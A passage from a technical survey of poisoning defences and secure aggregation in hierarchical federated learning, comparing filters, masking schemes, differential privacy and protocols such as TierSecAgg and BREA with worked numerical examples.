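When attackers control a group, an edge median discards the honest minority's updates, and the cloud server cannot recover them. *SHIELD* divides the filtering differently between the two levels. Siriwardhana's *Robust federated learning for resilient distributed networking* describes a design in which each edge server sorts its clients' updates into clusters, removes outliers and combines the updates within each cluster. The top-level server then selects the best cluster to build the global model.

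In principle this could avoid the losses from filtering at two levels. In the earlier example, there were 33 attackers, three in each of 11 groups. If every edge server forwards honest and malicious clusters separately, along with the number of clients in each, the cloud server can count 72 clients on one side and 33 on the other. The attackers would again need a majority of 53. But this works only if the clusters separate cleanly, and forwarding two models per edge server doubles the uploads to the cloud server.

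In *Robust Aggregation Technique Against Poisoning Attacks in Multi-Stage Federated Learning Applications* (2024), Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues tested a three-layer defence on an augmented-reality application. They varied the attackers' position, which is an important factor. *SHIELD* (2025) adds several datasets, attack strategies and data distributions, and reports effective protection with a negligible loss of accuracy without an attack. Siriwardhana later extended the defence to hierarchies with more layers.

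In this work, the attackers are clients and the aggregators are honest. A compromised edge server could invent a large cluster and report a high client count for it. An attacker who controls only clients could keep its updates within the spread of the honest ones, as in the Min-Max attack described earlier, so that malicious and honest updates never form separate clusters.

### Filters for vehicles

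Cars are a hard case because they constantly join and leave groups, and the machine that combines their updates may itself be a car. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2023) warn in *Toward Robust Hierarchical Federated Learning in Internet of Vehicles* that the intermediate machines may also be a threat. Their defence, RoHFL, shrinks oversized updates with a logarithm and gives each participant a reputation that affects its weight. RoHFL predates both SHFL and Gouge's thesis, each of which claims to be the first defence of its kind for hierarchies.

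If the server replaces an update's length r with log(1 + r), an honest update of length 1 becomes 0.69 and a malicious one of length 50 becomes 3.9. This reduces the attacker's advantage from a factor of 50 to under 6. Scaling cannot detect an update of ordinary length that points the wrong way, so the method uses reputation scores for that. Zhou and colleagues prove that training converges and report better robustness than earlier methods. A known weakness of reputation scores is that an attacker can behave well until its score is high and then send poisoned updates.

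HaghighiFard and Coleri (2025), in *Secure Cluster-Based Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, check both the cars and the cluster heads, the cars that act as edge servers. The final aggregation takes place in the mobile operator's core network, which is the only part they have to trust. The method combines several tests:

- A Z-score measures how many standard deviations the length of a car's update is from the mean length. For a cluster head, the test uses the distance between its model and the global model.
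- Cosine similarity compares the direction of an update with the average direction. It is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one.
- A reliability score combines a car's past accuracy, how often it contributes and how often it has failed a test. Cars with low scores are excluded for a while and then reassessed.
- A comparison between clusters looks for groups of cluster heads that mislead the server together.

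The simulated attackers either add random noise or reverse the sign of the gradient step they send. Under both attacks together, the system converged 17.1% faster than with only one of the two statistical tests, and 8.7% faster than a system that used both tests but none of the other features. When updates had to travel over three hops, it converged 15.6% and 7.1% faster, respectively. About half of the gain therefore comes from combining the two tests.

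Both tests are unreliable in small groups. Among five cars, the largest possible Z-score is 2, however long the attacker's update is, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. A threshold of 3, a common choice for outliers, therefore cannot exclude any car in a group of ten or fewer. The cosine test can fail because one large update can reverse the average. If four honest cars send +1 and an attacker sends −10, the average is −1.2, which points in the attacker's direction and makes the honest updates look wrong. The test works against a sign-reversed update of ordinary length, which leaves the average at +0.6. The attacks in the simulation were of this milder kind.

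In the 2026 version of this work, *Secure cluster-based hierarchical federated learning in vehicular networks*, Haghighifard and Ergen state that the hierarchy can amplify the effect of poisoned vehicles. Other recent designs also combine filtering with the structure of the network. *Robust hierarchical federated learning with dual-layer filtering mechanism* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks on both local data and transmitted models. An edge filter cannot stop an attacker who alters a model on its way from the edge to the cloud, so at least one filter has to be in the cloud. *FedHSQA* (2025) links a car's anomaly score to quantization, the rounding that operators already use to save bandwidth.

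### Tracing group alarms back to clients

If only the cloud server filters updates, the operator still has to find the malicious clients within a flagged group. Gouge does this by counting how often each client appears in flagged groups.

Whether this works depends heavily on group size. Suppose 20% of clients are malicious, the detector never errs and the operator reshuffles the groups every round. A malicious client is then always in a flagged group. In groups of five, an honest client is in a flagged group 59% of the time, and the chance of this happening ten times in a row is only 0.5%. In groups of 20, those figures rise to 98.6% and 86%, so ten rounds of flags barely help the operator tell honest clients from malicious ones. If the groups are fixed, the method can't distinguish between clients in the same group.

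### Honest clients that look like attackers

The last two rows of the SHFL table show that a defence can do worse than plain averaging. With single-class clients and 30 of them using random labels, plain averaging reached 79% on digits and Multi-Krum reached 38%, so the defence lowered accuracy far more than the attack did. Tavallaie and colleagues explain that Multi-Krum keeps choosing clients whose updates are close to the majority and so never learns from the rest. Their own method, SHFL, also did worse than plain averaging on IID photographs with 30 such attackers, reaching 41% compared with 49%.

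Suppose each of five honest clients has pictures of a different digit, and one parameter links a feature found only in sevens to the answer "seven". The client with the sevens sends an update of 0.8 for this parameter, and the others send 0 because their pictures don't contain the feature. The average is 0.16, so the model gradually learns the feature. The median and trimmed mean are both 0, and Krum picks one of the zeros, so under any of these three rules the model never learns it.

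A cleverer rule would not solve this. The usual definition of robustness, which Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, also use, requires that

(distance from the output to the honest average)² ≤ κ × (spread of the honest updates)

The server can't identify the honest clients, so the inequality has to hold for every possible set of them. If one of the five clients might be malicious, the four zeros might come from the honest clients. Their spread is zero, so the output has to be exactly zero. Any rule that satisfies the definition and tolerates one attacker in the group must therefore ignore the only client with sevens.

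In a hierarchy, an edge filter is affected by differences between clients in the same group, and a cloud filter by differences between groups. If each of the 21 groups has the same mix of digits and the edge servers take plain averages, all 21 edge models contain the same 0.16, and a cloud median keeps it. If each group has only one digit, an edge median keeps the 0.8 in the groups with sevens, but the cloud median discards those groups' updates.

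Grouping clients so that every edge server has the same data mix, which usually reduces drift, therefore suits a cloud filter and makes an edge filter more harmful. But if the edge servers use plain averages, 11 well-placed clients can take over the model. The operator can raise that number to 33 only by adding the edge filter that discards the sevens.

### Bucketing, mixing and clipping

Several methods try to make honest updates more alike before the filter compares them. Bucketing groups updates into small random buckets, averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. It is median of means again, with buckets that the server draws. Wang and colleagues note that buckets of two can reduce the breakdown point from 50% to 25%, because in the worst case each malicious update spoils a different bucket. For the 105 clients in a flat system, the number of attackers needed to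 defeat the rule falls from 53 to 27.

An edge server with five clients has only three buckets of at most two, so two attackers can control the median, instead of the three needed without bucketing. Bucketing doesn't preserve the sevens either, because one bucket averages 0.4 or 0.8 and the other two average 0, which leaves the median at 0. The method suits the cloud server better because it has more models to mix, but the edge servers have already averaged once. Grouping the 21 edge averages in twos gives 11 buckets, so six malicious clients in different groups can control the median.

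Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers the server expects. A far outlier then has little influence on the honest updates' averages. Wang and colleagues' theory guarantees an improvement only if the share of attackers is below κ/(8 + 9κ), where κ is the constant in the inequality above for the original rule. This threshold is always below one ninth, so the guarantee does not cover a group of five with even one attacker, a share of 20%.

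Centered clipping, proposed specifically for non-IID data, starts from an estimate of the average and limits how far each update can pull it. Wang and colleagues prove that attackers can still bias the result, and that the bias grows with the differences between honest clients and the share of attackers. In one of their examples, with ten honest updates scattered around (0, 0) and nine malicious ones around (10, 10), the estimate settles away from the honest average even when it starts there.

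Their alternative ignores any update beyond a threshold instead of shortening it, and in the example it converges towards the honest average. In tests on digits, clothing and photographs, it outperformed competing rules in most cases. But an attacker who knows the threshold can stay just inside it. With 20% malicious clients, the formula sets the threshold at twice the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average. Attackers at that distance keep their full weight and shift the first estimate by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 times the typical distance, as much as under clipping. This shift is larger in absolute terms when the honest clients differ more.

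### Guessing the number of attackers

The trimmed mean, Krum, nearest-neighbour mixing and SHFL all need an estimate of how many clients are malicious. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) showed in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that the error can be arbitrarily large if this estimate is too low. For example, a trimmed mean that removes one value at each end leaves one of two huge malicious values in the average.

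Guessing too high is safer but has a price. For n clients, f attackers and an estimate g that is at least f, Chen and colleagues prove that the constant κ of any rule that tolerates g attackers is at least

g / (n − f − g)

and that Krum combined with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor of this bound. The price is due even when there are no attackers.

The number of attackers is harder to guess in small edge groups because it varies more from group to group. Suppose again that 20% of clients are malicious at random. A flat server with 105 clients then has 21 attackers on average, and if it allows for 30, the actual number exceeds that only about 1% of the time. With 21 actual attackers, the bound on κ is 30/54, or 0.56.

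An edge server with five clients has one attacker among them on average. If the server allows for only one, 26% of groups will have more attackers than it allows for. Allowing for two cuts this to 5.8%, but raises the bound on κ to 1 in a group with one attacker, and from 0.25 to 0.67 in a group with none. The server can't allow for three, because no rule can tolerate a malicious majority.

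## Keeping updates secret while still checking them

The filters described so far compare updates with one another, so some server has to read them. Operators often want to prevent this because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, including poisoned ones. A hierarchy allows a compromise in which servers see only the sum of each group's updates and filter those sums.

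### What an update can give away

A model might predict a number from a picture by multiplying each pixel by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant. For a single training picture, the gradient for the weights is the picture multiplied by the prediction error, and the gradient for the constant is the error. Anyone who has both gradients can divide the first by the second and recover the picture exactly.

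Larger models, bigger batches and more local steps obscure this relationship but do not remove it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes gradient leakage attacks, in which someone on the server side tries to reconstruct a client's training data from its gradients. Early attacks mostly targeted clients that upload after each gradient step, as clients do when an edge server averages after every step (κ1 = 1).

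A malicious server can also alter the model it sends out so that the clients' gradients reveal more. *Hear No Evil* proposes that clients run a statistical check on the model's parameters before training, and argues that such checks keep these attacks from being a serious threat to practical systems. In a hierarchy, clients would have to check every edge model they receive. The check also doesn't protect against an honest-but-curious edge server, which sends out the correct model.

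### How masks cancel in a sum

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 2, and the server needs only the total, 13. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. A and B agree on 31, A and C on 58, and B and C on 76.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
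|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +31 +58 | 93 |
| B | 7 | −31 +76 | 52 |
| C | 2 | −58 −76 | 68 |

The three numbers add up to 213, or 13 modulo 100. The 93 from client A reveals nothing about its update to the server, because with random masks every update from 0 to 99 is equally likely to produce 93.

The scheme fails if a client drops out. Without C, the server gets 93 + 52 = 145, which is 45 modulo 100, instead of 4 + 7 = 11, because nothing cancels the masks that A and B share with C. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that any t of them restore it and fewer reveal nothing. Every client splits its secrets among the others in advance. If C drops out, the others send their pieces of C's secret to the server, which uses them to remove C's masks from the sum.

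If C was only slow, the server could use the restored masks to read C's late message. Each client therefore adds another mask of its own and splits that secret among the other clients too. The others release the pieces of a client's pairwise masks if it dropped out, or the pieces of its own mask if it delivered, but never both for the same client.

Masking adds little to bandwidth use in a small group. Clients exchange short seeds and expand them into long masks, so most of the overhead comes from the extra bits needed to hold the sum. For 20 clients with 16-bit numbers, each masked number needs 21 bits. Using the formula from Bonawitz and colleagues, a client with a 5.85-million-parameter network uploads about 1.31 times as much as it would without masks.

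### Why a filter cannot work on masked updates

The median of the masked numbers 93, 52 and 68 is 68, which is unrelated to C's update of 2. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) explains that a masked update looks like a uniformly random vector, so the server cannot pick out outliers. Norm clipping also fails, because the server cannot measure the length of a masked update.

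The extra digits also help an attacker. To hold the sum of 20 updates, the number range must be about 20 times as wide as for one update, so a malicious client can submit a value about 20 times larger than any honest one, which is just enough to replace the group's average. Masks can also conceal an inflated data count, because the server needs only the total number of training examples.

In *SAFELearning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran plain secure aggregation with a single attacker and found that the attacker could easily insert a backdoor into the global model.

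### Choosing the group size

If clients mask their updates only within a group, the masks cancel in the group's sum, and a server can compare groups. Small groups make better filters, but large groups hide each client better. With a share p of malicious clients, placed at random, the chance that a group of m clients contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^m

At p = 5%, this is 23% for groups of 5 and 64% for groups of 20. Groups of more than 13 contain an attacker more often than not. The following figures assume 100 clients:

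| Clients per group | Number of groups | Groups with an attacker | Chance that at least half of the groups have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 23% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 20 | 5 | 64% | 75% |

The last column shows the chance that attackers can control a median of the group sums in a given round. Doubling the group size from 5 to 10 raises this chance about fiftyfold. Half the groups contain an attacker when the group size is roughly 0.69/p, where p is the fraction of clients that are malicious. An operator who expects 1% of clients to be malicious can therefore use groups of up to 68, and one who expects 20% can use groups of only 3.

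A small group gives weak privacy. In a group of five, a server operator who colludes with four of the clients can subtract their updates from the total and read the fifth. Even without accomplices, the average of five updates reveals more about each client than the average of 20.

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo, 2021) describes SHARE, a protocol of this kind for a single server. SHARE puts clients into random groups, computes a masked sum for each group and can then apply any robust aggregation rule to these sums. As with bucketing, using groups of m clients divides the number of attackers that the rule tolerates by m.

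In one test, 12 of 60 clients replaced each class number in their training data with 9 minus that number, so that class 2 became class 7. The server used a trimmed mean that removed two thirds of its inputs. Without grouping, this rule would tolerate 40 attackers. Groups of three reduce the limit to 13, which still covers the 12 in the test. Training with groups of three reached the same accuracy as without an attack, but with larger groups accuracy fell and training began to diverge. Krum failed in the same way. Zeno++, which scores updates on test data held by the server, worked at every group size tried, but the server must have suitable data.

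Filtering by group also discards honest clients who share a group with an attacker. SHARE can therefore regroup the same updates several times and average the filtered results. But regrouping weakens the masks. Suppose four clients with updates A, B, C and D are paired in all three possible ways. The server then knows A + B, A + C and A + D, which add up to 2A plus the total of all four updates. It also knows the total, so it can work out A. Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of exposing an update approaches 1 as the number of regroupings grows, but they often got good results with one grouping.

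### Hiding the groups from the attackers

SAFELearning puts clients into random groups arranged in a tree. Clients mask their updates within a group, and further masks hide each group's sum from the server. The server can uncover only the leading digits of each sum. It can use them to detect a group whose sum is much larger than the others, but it learns little more from them than from the global model.

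The detection method relies on attackers having to enlarge their updates. Attackers who knew their groups could coordinate so that every group's sum grew by the same amount and none stood out. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the groups secret from the clients and redraw them every round. In tests on photographs where attackers were a small share of the clients, this reduced backdoor success to zero in most cases.

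Edge groups lack SAFELearning's protection because a phone knows which base station it is connected to. Attackers could place one phone at each station and enlarge all their updates equally. To get the protection, an operator has to assign clients to groups at random across base stations, which gives up the short path from clients to a common edge server.

### Two servers and overlapping groups

A client can also hide its update by splitting it between two servers. In *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025), a client with update w draws random noise z and sends w + z to one server and w − z to the other. Neither value alone reveals w clearly, but their average is exactly w.

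The design replaces an earlier one, LSFL, in which a single dishonest client could expose every client's update. In LSFL, one server sent the other half of each client's share minus the global average. Suppose the average is 5 and two clients' shares are 8 and 14. The values sent are −1 and 2. If the first client reveals its share to the receiving server, the server can double the difference between the two values, add 8 and get the second client's share, 14. The server already holds the other share of every update, so it can now reconstruct them all.

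DSFL compares overlapping groups instead of single clients. In the basic setting, ten clients form six groups of three, plus one group of all ten. One server computes how far each group's average is from the overall average, then scores each client by adding up the distances of its groups. The other server keeps the clients whose scores are closest to the median. Clients it rejects lose credits, and those that run out are excluded from training.

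Herath and colleagues argue that no server can solve for a single client's update, because there are only seven group sums for ten unknown updates. But in their example, one group contains clients 1, 6 and 8 and another contains clients 1, 6 and 9. Subtracting the two sums gives the exact difference between the updates of clients 8 and 9, so if client 9 works with the server that sees both sums, they can recover client 8's update. To prevent this leak, any two groups could share at most one client. The scores are also uneven. Client 1 belongs to three small groups and client 3 to only one, so client 1 would score three times as high even if all the groups looked alike.

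DSFL still depends on its two servers not colluding, because together they can combine their halves and read every update, although the abstract says the design removes this assumption. Adding redundant servers does not solve the problem. *Prio* (2017), which describes a system that splits users' data among servers to compute statistics, gives a general argument for why. If s servers must produce a correct result even when k of them fail, the remaining s − k must be able to do it alone, so privacy holds against at most s − k − 1 colluding servers. With three servers and one allowed to fail, any two can break privacy.

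The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs is 97.15%, compared with 9.39% for plain averaging under attack. The higher figure is surprising because ResNet-18, the network used, usually reaches about 95% even when trained on all the data in one place.

### Edge servers that learn nothing

Hierarchical secure aggregation has a stricter privacy goal. *Optimal Communication and Key Rate Region for Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) requires that the cloud server learn only the sum of all clients' updates and that the edge servers, called relays, learn nothing, not even their own group's sum. Both guarantees must hold even if the server or a relay colludes with up to T clients. They are also information-theoretic, meaning that no amount of computing power can break them.

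Their smallest example has two relays with three clients each, and T = 1. A trusted party draws four random numbers, N1 to N4, and uses them to make six masks:

- Clients of relay 1: N1, N2 and N3
- Clients of relay 2: −N1 + N4, −N2 + N4 and −N3 − 2N4

Each relay adds the masked updates it receives. The first relay's sum contains the mask N1 + N2 + N3, and the second relay's sum contains the same mask with a minus sign. The cloud server adds the two sums, and the masks cancel. A relay that colludes with one client from the other group still cannot remove any masks, because that client's mask and the three masks in the relay's own group are all independent.

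Zhang and colleagues proved that this takes at least one symbol per parameter on every link, the same as sending the update without protection, and that their scheme achieves this minimum. A relay with 20 clients still forwards one sum instead of 20 updates. The hierarchy also needs less randomness. For 1,000 phones, 50 base stations and T = 10, the trusted party must generate random numbers equal in length to 59 updates, compared with 999 for the same phones in the standard flat scheme.

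The task is impossible if a relay can collude with every client outside its own group, because it could then reproduce all the other relays' messages and compute the total itself. With 50 groups of 20, this would take 980 colluding clients, so the limit matters only in very small systems.

Later papers remove some of the assumptions:

- **The trusted party.** Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capacity of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Groupwise Keys*, let every set of G clients share a key of its own. With G = 1 the task is impossible, since no other client can cancel a mask that only one client knows. With pairs of clients in the 1,000-phone system, their formula gives a key about a thousandth as long as an update. Each phone holds 999 such keys, which together are about as long as one update.
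- **Dropouts.** Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation*, add another round of messages to remove leftover masks. This works only if the smallest possible number of surviving clients exceeds T. If at least 40 of the 50 relays survive with at least 15 clients each, and up to 100 clients collude, each client's extra message is only 3% of the length of an update.
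- **Colluding relays.** In the scheme of Xu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *On hierarchical secure aggregation against relay and user collusion*, each client connects to n relays and sends a message 1/n as long as its update to each. Its total upload therefore doesn't grow, unlike in Fed-MS, where a client may send full copies to several servers. The scheme assumes a trusted cloud server and limits only what relays and clients can learn.

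Nobody can filter individual updates in these schemes, because only the final total is readable. A single malicious client can therefore set the global model to any value. The schemes also rule out edge averaging, because a relay that can't read its group's sum has no edge model to send back. Every edge round would have to go through to the cloud (κ2 = 1). The operator still saves communication by having fewer senders on the link to the cloud, but no longer saves any by having fewer cloud rounds.

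### Adding noise at different tiers

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one client's data. Clients or servers cap the size of each update, then add random noise. Unlike masks, the noise does not cancel, so the model loses some accuracy. The size of this loss depends on which machines add the noise.

Suppose noise with standard deviation σ is enough to hide one client in a sum. With 1,000 clients and 50 edge servers, the possibilities are:

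| Who adds the noise | Noise in the total | Whom clients have to trust with their updates | Filters that see noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every client | 31.6σ | Nobody | Edge and cloud |
| Every edge server | 7.1σ | Their edge server | Cloud only |
| The cloud server | σ | Edge and cloud servers | None |

Total independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources, by a factor of about 31.6 for 1,000 sources and 7.1 for 50. Adding noise at the edge server suits a hierarchy well if clients trust that server, because it can filter exact updates before adding the noise. A compromised edge server could leave the noise out.

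Noise added by clients makes poisoning harder to detect because it makes Byzantine messages harder to distinguish from honest ones. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (2023) shows this for networks without a central server. Its error bound multiplies the noise variance by a factor that depends on the quality of the robust aggregation rule, so noise does more harm when the rule is weak. Similarly, under the previous section's definition of robustness, the permitted squared error quadruples if noise quadruples the spread of the honest updates.

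*Towards robust and privacy-preserving federated learning in edge computing* (Zhou, Zheng and Jia, 2024) presents RoPPFL, a framework for hierarchical federated learning. Clients add noise to their updates, and the framework then uses the similarity between updates to limit the effect of malicious ones. The paper analyses RoPPFL's convergence and privacy and reports better performance than earlier methods.

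Frequent edge averaging means clients must add more noise to each upload, because every upload reveals a little more about their data. For a fixed overall privacy guarantee, the noise per upload has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of uploads. In the 2019 photograph experiments of Liu and colleagues, clients uploaded 710 times in the hierarchical system with κ2 = 10 and 195 times in the flat system, so each upload in the hierarchical system would need about 1.9 times as much noise.

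### TierSecAgg: secret votes at two levels

In *TIERSECAGG*, Joo, Hong and Shin present TierSecAgg, a protocol that protects sign votes, in which each client sends only a plus or a minus for every parameter. They make different trust assumptions at the protocol's two tiers. In the client-to-edge tier, they assume that the edge server is honest but curious and that some clients may send corrupted data or drop out. In the edge-to-cloud tier, they assume that up to t of the Q edge servers may be malicious, while the cloud server is honest but curious and does not collude with them.

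Ordinary masks are not enough for votes because they reveal the exact count. If five clients vote and the total is +5, the edge server knows how every client voted. TierSecAgg reveals only the majority, in these steps:

1. Each client splits its vote into Shamir shares and sends one share to every other client in its group.
2. Each client adds up the shares it holds, which gives it a share of the group's total.
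3. The clients subtract a random mask that none of them knows, and the edge server reconstructs and broadcasts the masked total.
4. From this number and material prepared in advance, each client computes a share of the majority, plus or minus.
5. The edge server combines these shares and learns only the majority.

The fourth step works because a polynomial can represent the majority rule. With five clients, the total can only be −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5, and a suitable polynomial gives −1 for the negative totals and +1 for the positive ones.

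At the upper tier, each edge server multiplies its group's majority vote by the group's weight and adds a mask that cancels when summed across all edge servers. It then splits the masked result into shares and gives one to every edge server. The cloud server publishes a random number, which the edge servers use to check that all the shares are consistent. They then forward their shares to the cloud server, which reconstructs the masked results and adds them. The cloud server learns the weighted total but not any single group's vote, unless the total reveals it, as when all groups agree.

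At the upper tier, each edge server masks its result to keep the cloud server from learning the group's vote, and splits the result to tie the masked number to a consistent report.

### Four kinds of misbehaviour by edge servers

Joo and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a malicious edge server can cheat:

| Misbehaviour | What the edge server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Gives other edge servers shares that do not fit together | The consistency check detects it |
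| Channel splitting | Tells the cloud server one thing and the other edge servers another | Impossible, because its report reaches the cloud only through the shares |
| Late repudiation | Later denies what it reported | The other edge servers' shares prove what it sent |
| Semantic fabrication | Correctly shares a false result | Undetected |

The protocol tolerates fewer than a quarter of the edge servers being malicious. Any t + 1 correct shares determine a result, so Q − t − 1 shares are spare. Correcting a corrupted share takes two spare shares, and replacing a missing one takes one. Handling t corrupted and t missing shares at once therefore takes 3t spare shares, so 4t must be less than Q. The protocol can tolerate two malicious servers out of ten, but none if there are four or fewer servers in total.

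This limit applies to corrupted shares. Joo and colleagues give a separate bound for false results. An edge server that reverses its group's vote changes the global total by twice its weight, so t malicious servers can change it by at most 2t times the largest weight. With ten edge servers of weight 3, two malicious ones can change the total by 12. They can reverse a 6–4 vote, which has a total of 6, but not an 8–2 vote, which has a total of 18. They can also turn a 7–3 vote into a tie, which the tested system settles as plus.

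The bound assumes that the false result is itself a plus or a minus with the correct weight. The protocol does not enforce this, because the mask hides the number from the cloud server. The tests used arithmetic modulo 61 for a total weight of 30. If one malicious edge server adds 30 to its report, an honest total of 6 becomes 36, which the cloud server reads as −25, and an honest total of −6 becomes 24, so one edge server could reverse every vote except a tie. A larger modulus would let the cloud server detect totals above 30, but not smaller shifts. The operator needs a proof that each report is a valid vote. Joo and colleagues leave detecting false results to future work and suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret.

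### What happened with three malicious edge servers

The main test used recordings from motion sensors, which the model sorts into six activities, with ten edge servers and three clients under each. Without an attack, accuracy was 91.6%. With malicious edge servers it was:

| Attack | One malicious | Two malicious | Three malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation, with protection | 91.6% | 91.6% | 18.9% |
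| Equivocation, without protection | 93.6% | 92.3% | 90.1% |
| Reversed votes | 93.6% | 92.3% | 90.1% |
| Random votes | 92.8% | 93.4% | 93.3% |

With three equivocating servers, the system aborted every round, so the model learned nothing and its accuracy stayed close to random guessing. Without protection, it would have reached 90.1%. In this test, the defence reduced accuracy far more than the attack did. The attack was so mild that accuracy with one attacker was, by chance, slightly above the baseline.

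The protected results also come from a simple rule in the simulation, which corrected the attack for up to two malicious servers and aborted for three. The protocol itself is stricter, because the cloud server aborts the round if honest edge servers hold inconsistent shares or if any edge server reports a wrong value in the consistency check. One persistent attacker could therefore stop training.

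When the joint check fails, Joo and colleagues propose that the cloud server try to reconstruct each edge server's result separately. Within the quarter limit, an honest server's result can always be reconstructed, so a failure proves that the edge server cheated. The cloud server then treats that edge server as a dropout, leaves out its report and flags it for removal. This fallback takes Q times as much work as the normal check, but a persistent attacker can trigger it only once.

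The fallback is untested and lacks a step. The masks cancel only when the sum includes every edge server's result. If the cloud server leaves one result out, masks from the other edge servers remain in the sum, just as client C's absence turned 11 into 45. The remaining edge servers would have to reveal the masks they share with the excluded server.

With six clients per group, the lower tier recovered as designed from one client's corrupted shares plus one dropout, or from three dropouts alone, with no loss of accuracy. But a poisoned client can submit valid shares of a false vote, and the group then counts it like any other. The protocol also doesn't check that a client's secret vote is a single plus or minus.

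Keeping sign votes secret removes most of their communication saving. With six edge servers and five clients per server, the clients' messages total 4.19 MB per round, compared with 0.14 MB for unprotected votes and 4.47 MB for full-precision updates. Preparing the masks takes a further 94.5 MB per round, although clients can do this while they train. A variant reduces both figures but assumes the attacker has limited computing power.

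### Checking inputs without reading them

The BREA protocol, by So and colleagues, filters individual updates while keeping them secret. Each client splits its update into shares and sends one to each of the others. The clients use these shares to compute the distances between updates, and the server reconstructs the distances but not the individual updates. It then picks the updates that lie closest together, much as Krum does, and learns their sum. In tests with 40 clients, training converged with up to 12 malicious ones.

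Whether a protocol stops poisoning depends on what its filter can compare:

| Protocol | What a filter can compare | A poisoned update in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks (Bonawitz and colleagues) | Nothing | Passes |
| Hierarchical secure aggregation (Zhang and colleagues) | Nothing | Passes |
| *TIERSECAGG* | Nothing | Passes as a vote |
| SHARE (Velicheti and colleagues) | Group sums | Filter may remove its whole group |
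| *SAFELearning* | Leading digits of group sums | Filter may remove its group if the update is very large |
| *DSFL* | Averages of overlapping groups | Filter may remove the client |
| RoPPFL (Zhou and colleagues) | Similarity of noisy updates | Filter may limit its influence |
| BREA (So and colleagues) | Distances between updates | Filter may remove the client |

The protocols in the first three rows protect only the correctness of the calculation. TierSecAgg repairs damaged shares, so it guarantees that the result matches what clients and edge servers entered, even if some of those entries are false.

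BREA is hard to use in small edge groups. To tolerate A attackers and D dropouts, keep updates secret from T colluding clients and select m updates, it needs at least

2A + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T)

clients. Even one attacker and one selected update require six clients, so a group of five is too small. A group of 20 can tolerate four attackers and select nine updates. But each client then sends 19 shares, each at least as large as the update itself, which for a 23.4 MB model is about 445 MB per round over the near link. The convergence proof also assumes IID data, and So and colleagues note that distances alone can't separate an attack from unusual but honest data.

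Protocols that compute on hidden updates are also easy to get wrong. ShieldFL, a scheme with two servers, checks encrypted gradients for poisoning. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) shows that ShieldFL hides all clients' gradients and the previous round's combined gradient with the same random noise. If one of these gradients leaks, a server can subtract it from its hidden version to find the noise and then read all the others. Using different noise for each gradient would break the comparison that detects poisoning, so the proposed repair adds the noise to the result of the comparison instead.
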